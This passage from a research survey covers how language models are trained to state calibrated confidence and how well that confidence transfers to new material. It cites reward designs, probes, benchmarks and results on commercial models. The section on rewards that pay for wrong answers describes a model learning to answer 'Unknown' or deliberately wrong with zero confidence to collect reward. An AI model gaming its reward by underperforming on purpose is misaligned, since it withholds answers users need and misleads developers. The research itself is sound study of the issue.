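|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar ones, it cut the error roughly in half, whereas training for correctness alone increased it. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model trained for correctness gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but it remarked in its analysis that this person was not well known in the field and stated 25% confidence.

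The written analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose only to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets. When they prompted the model trained for correctness to write an analysis, its ECE stayed at 0.34 and 0.39.

An average ECE of 0.21 is still a large error, and it varied widely across the six sets. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.16 on graduate-level science questions, 0.19 and 0.20 on two sets of mathematics problems, 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Given the size of the last two errors, the model must have been mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% of the questions right, and mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. If the errors on each set all ran one way, its average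 confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. Its confidence was lower on the harder set, but the difference was much smaller than the difference in accuracy.

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues explain that it stated between 85% and 100% confidence on every question, and nine in ten of its answers happened to be right. One set of questions is therefore not enough to judge a method. They also repeated the experiment, training on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR then had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for training for correctness. RLCR's ECE on SimpleQA was still 0.54.

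Other groups have since trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods. They confirm that it improves calibration but often find a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics. A Llama model with eight billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy with RLCR and 59.5% with training for correctness alone. The loss was two points on Qwen2.5-7B and less than one on the newer Qwen3-8B. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of two to three points on Qwen3-8B in both mathematics and programming, averaged over three training runs.

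This doesn't contradict the algebra, which shows what earns the most reward, not how close a particular training run will get to it. A model has to learn two things at once from one score, and a run of limited length may leave it worse at one of them. Lee and Lee recovered much of the lost accuracy by also asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning, and penalizing it when that confidence was high and the answer was wrong. Their Llama model then scored 56.7%, and its ECE on unfamiliar subjects was 0.19 instead of 0.28.

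### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR gives equal weight to correctness and to the squared error of the stated confidence, and there is limited room to change this. Suppose a developer who cares more about calibration multiplies the squared error by k. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of p − k × p × (1 − p). With k = 2 this equals p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On those questions, the model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

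Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. They allow any pair of formulas, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, that meets three conditions: more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, honest confidence gets the highest reward, and a better answer never gets a lower reward than a worse one. If the formulas encourage honesty, they meet the third condition at every level of confidence as long as a right answer given with almost no confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. RLCR only just meets this requirement, because both answers get 0. With k = 2, the right answer gets −1, so the reward fails.

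They then trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to see whether it would exploit the flaw, and on some material it did. When they doubled the weight on squared error, accuracy on an edited version of HotpotQA was lower than with training for correctness, at 53% instead of 63% on easy questions, 23% instead of 43% on medium ones and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems dropped to zero, while on another it barely changed. With RLCR's own weights, accuracy on the edited HotpotQA stayed within about a point of training for correctness at every level of difficulty. The model that exploited the flaw sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, including on many questions that it could have answered.

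The logarithmic score has a similar flaw. It is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), an honest model's expected reward is negative until its chance of being right reaches about 65%. Damani and colleagues showed the effect in a toy game where a model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model gave the invalid answer almost every time with the logarithmic score, but with the squared error it kept predicting and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The model they trained on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score did not start giving invalid answers, so the flaw does not always matter in practice. Tan and colleagues found that weakening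 the logarithmic penalty and keeping confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 removes the incentive to give invalid answers.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses a logarithmic reward with such limits. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the model first learns to answer questions, and the developer then trains only its confidence, so the second stage cannot make its answers worse. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this method and with RLCR. RLCR had the lower ECE on mathematics, 0.14 against 0.17, but *Rewarding Doubt* had the lower ECE on eight sets of general questions, 0.24 against 0.31.

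Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with betting. Adam Kalai and colleagues had proposed a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducts t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering makes sense only if you are more than 80% sure. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward with their three properties is equivalent to a mixture of such quizzes with different values of t, apart from fixed amounts that don't depend on confidence. In RLCR's mixture, the quiz with threshold t has weight 2 × (1 − t). Stating 70% has the same effect as answering every quiz with a threshold below 70% and declining the others. RLCR therefore gives a model practice in acting on its stated confidence as a subjectivist expects, which GPT-4o did poorly when Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold in their instructions.

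A developer can also choose to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. RLCR penalizes stated confidences of 95% and 45% equally when the true probability of being correct is 70%. Tan and colleagues designed rewards of both uneven kinds, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. The makers of a medical assistant might want a model that errs towards underconfidence, but its users would need to know this to read its figures correctly.

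### Training the figure directly

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to state its confidence only indirectly, because a model that writes "90" and receives a score learns only about 90. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to every whole percentage from 0 to 100 just before it writes one. The method calculates the squared error each percentage would incur, given whether the answer was right, and averages these errors, weighted by the model's probabilities.

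If the answer is wrong and the model has a 60% chance of writing 90 as its confidence and a 40% chance of writing 30, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 0.52. Training lowers the loss by shifting probability from 90 toward 30 and lower numbers. When the answer is right, training shifts probability toward higher numbers. Li and colleagues prove that, over many cases with the same chance of being right, the loss is smallest when the model always writes the percentage nearest to that chance. The method needs only right-or-wrong grades, not a correct confidence for each answer.

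ConfTuner reports results for three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, trained on HotpotQA and tested on it and four other datasets. Llama's expected calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from an average of 0.23 to 0.13 on the other datasets. Ministral's fell from 0.68 to 0.10 and from 0.38 to 0.21. Qwen improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42 and from 0.31 to 0.25. ConfTuner does not train the reasoning that comes before the answer, so in a model that thinks at length, a remark such as "I'm certain" can contradict the final confidence figure.

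Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, deal with that contradiction by rewriting the model's own reasoning. They first used 10,000 graded trivia questions to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the chance that an answer is right from the model's internal activity just before it answers. The probe's estimates were much better calibrated than the figures the model wrote. They then had the model answer more questions, replaced each confidence figure in its text with the probe's estimate, kept only the texts whose wording suited the new figure, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. In one example, the model had named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow, but the training text kept York and changed the figure to 66%. After training, the expected calibration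 error (ECE) of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on trivia from the same source and from 0.54 to 0.11 on other sets of factual questions.

The result on unfamiliar sets is better than RLCR's, but the two are not directly comparable. All of Xi and colleagues' sets consist of factual questions, whereas RLCR was tested on a change of subject. When Xi and colleagues applied the probe to mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate. All the models trained in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods work on the largest commercial models.

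### The habits a model starts with

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence figure only if the model writes it. This is a problem for models that rarely express doubt, like the three open models in which Wang and colleagues found confidence clustered at a few high values. They call this initial tendency a confidence prior and show that it is hard to change through training because the push towards or away from a figure equals the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the difference between that figure's expected reward and the model's average reward.

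Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right. If it states 95% confidence half the time and 60% the other half, training pushes it strongly towards 60%. If it states 95% 99 times out of 100 and 60% only once, the push towards 60% is about 25 times weaker, even though 60% is the right figure in both cases. The more consistently the model states the wrong figure, the more slowly training corrects it. ConfTuner's loss also weights each figure by its probability, so in theory it has the same weakness, but it doesn't require the model to produce the rare figure first.

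The same pattern appears after training. Wang and colleagues compared an RLCR-trained model's results on two sets of math problems. Its accuracy was 39% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

They try to weaken the habit before reinforcement learning begins. They draw 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own grade, 1 or 0. If the model got a question right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practices stating low confidence as often as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the answers, but to reason from only the right ones.

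Starting RLCR from this point reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions, and raised accuracy by nearly two points on both. Calibration also improved with *Rewarding Doubt* and the three other methods tested. So at least some of the calibration error that remained on unfamiliar questions in earlier experiments came from a poor starting point, which a developer can correct.

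### Could the model just say 70% every time?

A skeptic may object that rewarding calibration in training could produce a model whose stated confidence isn't useful. The constant model in the worked example stated 70% every time and was perfectly calibrated.

A model trained to minimize ECE might learn to state the same figure for every question, but RLCR uses the squared error, which also rewards higher confidence on the questions the model is more likely to get right. In the worked example, the model that stated 80% or 60% had a Brier score 0.01 better than the constant one's, so under RLCR its reward would be 0.01 higher per question. If its chances were 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, the advantage would be about 0.06. An honest model with chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², so its advantage equals the variance of p, which measures how widely its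 chances differ across questions. A constant figure is therefore the best choice only if all the questions are equally hard for the model or it cannot tell which are harder.

Damani and colleagues checked whether this had happened in their models. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's stated confidence covered the whole range, with many figures between 40% and 80%, and at each level the share of right answers was close to the stated figure. The model trained for correctness put nearly everything above 90%. The RLCR model's AUROC was 0.69, against 0.50 for the other model, which confirms that its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

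Later work partly supports the skeptic. Fan and colleagues found that RLCR and a related method still left Qwen3-8B with only a handful of common confidence values, which right and wrong answers often shared. With RLCR, someone who wanted to accept only answers above a certain confidence had 12 to 15 distinct cutoffs to choose from. In a training run that Wang and colleagues plotted, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, as if the model were shifting its few common values to fit its average accuracy. Over all their mathematics tests, however, the RLCR model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the untrained model, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.72. The bonus for discrimination therefore has an effect, but the bonus can be as small as the 0.01 in the worked example, and a model that usually says 95% may receive little of it.

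Fan and colleagues calculate confidence from the model's probabilities instead of asking it to write a number. They reserve two special symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, and use the relative probability the model assigns to them. This produces hundreds of distinct values. On mathematics problems, a model trained on programming had an ECE of 0.12 with this method, against 0.17 with RLCR. An app could display the confidence value, but someone with access only to the model's text could not obtain it.

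The limitation of AUROC that Xia and colleagues simulated also appears in practice. When Xi and colleagues compared several answers to each question, their probe ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65, and picking the answer it scored highest worked about as well as a majority vote. The probe mostly detected which questions the model can answer. That is still useful, because a gardener who sees low confidence on every question about figs in pots knows to ask someone else.

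RLCR also did not remove all contradictions. On unfamiliar material, the confidence an RLCR model gave to incompatible answers in separate attempts often added up to more than 100%, although the total was closer to 100% than for the model trained for correctness. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, address this by having the model give several answers at once, each with its own confidence, and scoring each confidence by its squared error. Where only one answer can be right, an additional reward keeps the total at or below 100%. Given a patient with a fever who was coughing blood, a model trained this way listed tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a set of medical cases, it found more of the plausible diagnoses than an RLCR model that answered three times (0.77 per case on the paper's measure, against 0.65). But its top answer was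 right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give a single answer.

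## Does trained calibration carry over to questions nobody graded?

After RLCR training, a model's confidence figures were nearly right on familiar kinds of question but much less accurate on other kinds. The gardener's question about the fig tree is probably unfamiliar, so it matters what the model has learned to base its figures on.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy. On questions close to the training material, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On less similar questions, it mostly tracked how strongly the model favored its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

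### What grading teaches a model

The questions were all multiple-choice and came in five sets. Two sets covered academic subjects such as law and chemistry, with four or ten options per question. One covered medicine, and two were computer-generated arithmetic. In each set, the researchers withheld whole topics for testing. In medicine, for example, the models trained on anatomy, surgery and other subjects, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

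With a fixed list of options, the researchers could read the probability that a model gave to each one. They define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how strongly the probabilities concentrate on one option, right or wrong:

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, the sum of −p × ln p over the options. Output consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose there are four options and A is right:

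| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The first and last rows have the same output consistency, although the model almost always gets the first question right and the last one wrong.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to write down its chance of answering a question correctly, without answering it. These estimates had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. The researchers then adjusted a copy of each model and added a probe that estimated the original model's accuracy from the copy's internal activity. On the withheld topics, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Part of the gain may come from replacing written estimates with a probe, but confidence estimates improved for every model on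 every set.

A correlation of 0.73 on new topics does not by itself show that calibration transferred, because confidence can track how consistently a model answers rather than how accurately. When Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the medical test, the points formed a U. Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right, lower on those it got right about half the time, and higher again on many it almost never got right. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the model scored below that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. Plotted against output consistency, the same confidence figures formed nearly a straight line, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

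Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. The withheld topic was easy multiplication, and the training questions included easy addition and harder multiplication, so every test question closely resembled questions in training. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, confidence again tracked output consistency more closely than accuracy.

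They also measured how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer confidence came to output consistency and the further it moved from accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). The models picked up output consistency early in training and only later learned how accurate they were on particular training questions.

Yax and colleagues distinguish between a model reading its own state and an observer learning the model's record. A teacher can similarly judge a pupil's answer by how sure the pupil sounds, or by remembering that the pupil is bad at long division. Going by how sure the pupil sounds works to some extent in any subject, but going by the pupil's record requires having marked their work.

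A probe at the end of the network might merely pick up the answer probabilities the model is about to produce, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence became less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.55, but it still followed output consistency. The close match with accuracy in arithmetic and the effect of distance mostly disappeared. The finding about output consistency is therefore more robust than the finding about distance.

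### The same wrong answer ten times out of ten

Suppose you ask a model a four-option question ten times, and it answers B every time when the right answer is A. Its accuracy is 0 and its output consistency is 1. If its confidence follows output consistency, that confidence will be as high for B as for the questions it answers most reliably. Asking ten more times will produce ten more Bs. In one of their comparisons, Tian and colleagues used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, which would be 100% here.

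Training can still make confidence right on average. Suppose a model answers 100 graded questions this firmly, gets 85 right and cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. It can state 85% for all of them and be calibrated, like the model that always stated 70%. If it then moves to a subject with more popular misconceptions, where only 60 of its 100 firm answers are right, it still states 85%, and its ECE is 0.25.

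Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors on its own, because it can assign as much confidence to a false claim as to a true one. Their experiment doesn't settle this for the assistants people use now. Most of their models had between three and nine billion parameters, and all ran at reduced numerical precision. The models chose from fixed options without reasoning steps, and they gave their confidence before answering. A larger model that works through a problem and then reviews its answer might catch a mistake that it would make every time if it answered immediately.

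### Two clinics

Better reasoning would not help if the right answer has changed and nothing in the model's input shows the change. Suppose two clinics in different countries use the same assistant, and their doctors ask the same 100 questions and receive the same 100 answers. In the first country, 80 are right. In the second, the health authorities have just revised the guidelines, which makes 30 of those 80 answers wrong, so only 50 are right.

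The model's words, token probabilities and internal activity are identical in both clinics, so any method that computes confidence from them must produce the same figures in both. An average confidence of 80% is correct in the first clinic but 30 points too high in the second. An average of 65% is 15 points off in both, and any other average is more than 15 points off in at least one.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that graded cases alone cannot establish how accurate a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, will be in a new setting. This holds even if the developer knows everything about the graded cases, including how often each kind of question had each right answer, and knows exactly which questions will arrive in the new setting. The developer still needs a further assumption that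 fixes how the right answers depend on the questions. Calibration training also uses graded cases, so it has the same limit.

Medical guidelines do change in this way. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between older and newer versions of real guidelines. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know." GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

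Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date when the model's training data ended. A developer who warned users only about anything newer than that date would therefore miss part of the decline. The researchers suggest that established guidance appears more often in training data because more texts cite it. If so, a model may consistently repeat an outdated recommendation, and a confidence figure that tracks output consistency would then be high.

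Letting the assistant look things up removes the tie, because in the second clinic it could find the revised guideline, but it would still have to apply the revision properly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. Another model graded the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14, recognized the change in 98% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 92%, but its answer fully reflected the revision in only 78%. Typical failures included omitting a condition that determines which patients qualify. Access to the new text therefore helps a great deal, but the old relation between confidence and accuracy may no longer hold.

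### What has to stay the same

Garg and colleagues discuss two standard assumptions that let researchers estimate accuracy in a new setting without outcomes. Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but for each kind of question, the probability that a given answer is right stays the same. Every kind of question in the new setting must also have appeared among the graded ones. Under label shift, how often each answer is right changes, but the questions with a given right answer look the same as before.

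The two assumptions can give different results from the same information. Suppose an assistant diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever and rules it out in everyone else. Of 100 graded patients, 50 had flu, and 45 of those had a fever. Of the 50 without flu, 15 had a fever. The assistant was therefore right about 45 + 35 = 80 patients, and 45 of its 60 flu diagnoses (75%) were correct.

At a new clinic, 78 of 100 patients have a fever, and nobody yet knows who has flu. One possibility is a covariate shift. If the receptionist has been sending home some of the patients without a fever, a fever means the same as before, so flu diagnoses are still right 75% of the time and the assistant will diagnose 78 of the 100 patients correctly. Another possibility is a label shift. If there is an outbreak, and people with flu have fevers as often as before, then about 80 of the 100 have flu, flu diagnoses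 are right 92% of the time, and the assistant will diagnose 86 patients correctly. Estimating the assistant's accuracy requires knowing which shift has happened, because Garg and colleagues prove that no single method works for both.

Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, settled history or code in a fixed version of a programming language, where the right answer doesn't depend on who asks or when. It fails for tax rules, prices and treatment guidelines unless the question includes the date and place. It also fails when people leave out something important. Gardeners in Cornwall and Vermont could ask the same question about growing a fig tree against a north-facing wall but need different answers, because Vermont's winters are much colder. Label shift makes most sense when the right answer causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms, and only the frequency of each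 answer has changed.

A developer can also assume that answers with the same confidence score are right as often on new material as on graded material. Garg and colleagues built a method on a related assumption. If a classifier gets 80% of graded cases right, they find the score that 80% of the graded cases exceed. If only 60% of new cases exceed that score, they estimate that the classifier gets 60% of the new cases right. In their experiments, mostly with images, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those from earlier methods. For the two clinics, the method would estimate 80% accuracy both times.

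Confidence figures trained on trivia will carry over to gardening if an answer that the model gives nine times out of ten is right equally often in both subjects. That seems plausible if the model has read texts of similar quality on both, but less plausible if many of the gardening texts repeat the same mistake.

### Where transfer has worked

Several groups have trained models' confidence on one subject and found that calibration improved on others. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On graduate-level science questions and trivia, this gave better calibration than training a single confidence figure, though errors remained. The paper treats SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions on which RLCR also did badly, as a more extreme change from the training questions.

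Fan and colleagues' method likewise stayed ahead of RLCR when a model trained on programming was tested on mathematics. Separate predictors of a model's correctness can also transfer to new tasks, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that they transfer best between tasks that call for similar kinds of thinking.

These results show that trained confidence can beat the alternatives on new material, but it could do so without being calibrated there. Someone who acts on the figures needs to know whether answers given 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested this in a setting where a business automatically accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person.

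Researchers left a small model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged and fitted a probe to its internal activity using about 88,000 graded answers. Nearly all the questions asked for a fact from a given passage. The researchers then applied the probe, without adjusting it, to six other sets of questions about passages.

| | Familiar sets | Six new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model got right | 81% | 65% |
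| AUROC of the probe | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of answers scored above 0.5 | 95% | 88% |
| Share of answers accepted at 95% accuracy | 62% | 21% |

The probe still ranked answers fairly well, but at the original threshold, errors among the automatically accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. To get back to 95% accuracy, the business would need a stricter threshold, which it could find only by grading answers from the new sets. Even with the best possible threshold, it could automate only about a fifth of those answers. Part of the decline came from the model answering fewer questions correctly, and Alves and Vermeersch could not separate this from changes in the scores.

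The model's stated confidence was much less useful than the probe. Across 10,705 answers to familiar questions, the model stated only eight different confidence values, with an AUROC of 0.57, and no threshold produced a set of accepted answers that was 90% accurate. These results come from one small model, and a larger one may state more informative values.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence, makes all of its probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, chosen using graded answers. *BaseCal* (2026) found that a factor chosen on one set of factual questions stopped working on another where the model's accuracy was different. When accuracy changes, the probabilities have to change with it to stay calibrated, even though they may still rank the answers correctly.

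### Current models on different tasks

Outsiders can test whether the stated confidence of one of the largest commercial models is equally accurate on different tasks, but they cannot determine what calibration training contributed because they see only the finished product.

Sánchez (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026) wrote 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, such as credit memos and investment mandates. He asked six models each question three times, and required an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In one version, the models received only the documents containing the answer; in the other, they had to find them among many irrelevant ones.

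In the easier version, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers in the top confidence band, from 90 to 100. Its average confidence was 98.5, and it got 83% of the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro also put every answer in the top band. The overall averages below are calculated from Sánchez's results for each band, excluding 14 answers that had no numerical confidence.

| | Relevant documents only: average confidence | Right | With irrelevant documents: average confidence | Right |
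|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 85.2% | 93.8% | 72.8% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.6% | 82.9% | 94.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 were close to calibrated when given only the relevant documents. When the task became harder, all six models' confidence fell less than their accuracy, so their overconfidence grew by three to eight points. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small RLCR-trained model on harder mathematics.

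The automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" and the answer key had "$8.4 million." Accepting such variants would change 46 of the nearly 1,500 verdicts, about 3%, from wrong to right. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were defective. Without them, only two of the six drops in accuracy were clearly larger than chance would explain. Grading errors may therefore account for the small gaps in the table, but gaps of 15 points or more would require many more such errors.

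The overconfidence was far greater on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model settled nine. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates made overconfidence more likely, since the list favored problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated. The estimates were still useful for deciding what to try first. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70.

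In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits and asked whether each was a real photograph. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92.8% of the time, and its average confidence was within 0.1 points of that. Fable 5 was underconfident by about six points. Most of the models tested a month earlier had been overconfident, by as much as 29 points, so the newer releases were clearly better calibrated on this task. But calibration doesn't always improve with each release, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found on their private set of puzzles.

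GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.1 points on portraits and 16 points on financial documents. The Ultra version's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 51 points on open conjectures, but this figure is not strictly comparable because it comes from forecasts made before the attempt. Someone who had tested the model only on portraits would have concluded that its confidence needed no correction.

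A model's confidence may stop separating its right answers from its wrong ones when the task changes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models could judge authors' ages from their writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable relation to whether it was right. Checking the least confident answers first would not have helped a reader find errors from any of these three models.

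## The case for computing confidence from past outcomes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared pundits' ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005 with what happened. Optimists had given a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists had given 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Someone who knew this record could have read an optimist's 65% as 15%. Foster and Vohra (2011) quote these figures in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, a survey of research on calibration.

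Supporters of outcome records would treat a language model the same way. An app would look up how similar past answers turned out and show the user the share that were right. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher. If it rated a new list of conjectures, an app using this record would estimate about a one in four chance that the model would settle any conjecture it rated that highly.

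A local record can also show a clinic how often the answers are right in its own country, which training cannot do. The two clinics received the same answers, but 80% were right in one country and 50% in the other. If each clinic graded 50 of its answers, the first would find about 40 right and the second about 25.

### What five cases can tell

Suppose the garden center's record contains five customers with fig trees like the gardener's. The model told all five that their tree would live, and four of the trees did. Showing the gardener 80% would give five cases too much weight, since the figure would have been 60% if one more of those trees had died.

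The usual remedy is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and update it with each case. After r right answers out of n, the estimate is:

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

Four out of five gives 5/7, or 71%. The same calculation also gives an interval that contains the true rate with 90% probability.

| Record | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 50% | 5% to 95% |
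| 4 right out of 5 | 71% | 42% to 94% |
| 40 right out of 50 | 79% | 69% to 87% |
| 400 right out of 500 | 80% | 77% to 83% |

The gardener with the $60 tree and the $15 wrap should skip the wrap only if the tree's chance of surviving without it is above 75%. She should therefore buy the wrap at 71%, the estimate from five cases, and skip it at 79%, the estimate from 50. The decision with 50 cases is still close, because the interval includes 75%.

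Someone who knows that the model does well on plant questions in general could object to the uniform prior and start higher. This would change the estimate a lot with five cases and very little with 500. The app could also start from the model's own 80% and give it the weight of, say, ten earlier cases. If the model then got four of five new cases right, the estimate would stay at 80%. If it got only one right, the estimate would fall to 60%. With this method, the model's stated confidence affects the estimate most when there are few past outcomes.

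### Is a model the best judge of its own answers?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model has an advantage in judging its own answers because it produced them. They gave models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and let them answer in free text. They then trained two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether an answer was right, and had each judge its own answers and the other's.

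Llama judged its own answers with 81% accuracy, and Qwen judged them with 84%. On Qwen's answers, the two did about equally well. Qwen's greater knowledge of the material could explain its lead, so the researchers hid the answers and asked both models to predict from the question alone whether each would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

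They also had five smaller models judge one another without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, but it was worse at judging its own answers (an AUROC of 0.79) than the other models' (0.82 to 0.84). In some of the other comparisons, a model predicted itself best by a point or so, but models had no consistent advantage in judging themselves.

A model's internal activity can still be useful evidence despite these experiments, since Alves and Vermeersch's probe used it to rank answers well. But a model reviewing its own answer seems to do no better than another model of similar ability, so we lose nothing by using a separate predictor with access to the record instead.

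### Looking up cases, or learning from them

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of using a record. In one, a program found the five graded answers most similar to the new one and put them in the predictor's prompt. The predictor wrote a short analysis and stated a percentage. Its instructions allowed it to adjust for the model's past performance on similar examples if it was still unsure.

In the other, they trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 graded answers from the model it would judge, or on the combined records of eight models. The table shows the results for two of the models it judged.

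| Predictor | Llama3.1-8B's answers: ECE | AUROC | Gemma3-27B's answers: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no record | 0.160 | 0.81 | 0.160 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, five similar cases | 0.166 | 0.79 | 0.155 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, no record | 0.161 | 0.83 | 0.166 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, five similar cases | 0.103 | 0.86 | 0.119 | 0.80 |
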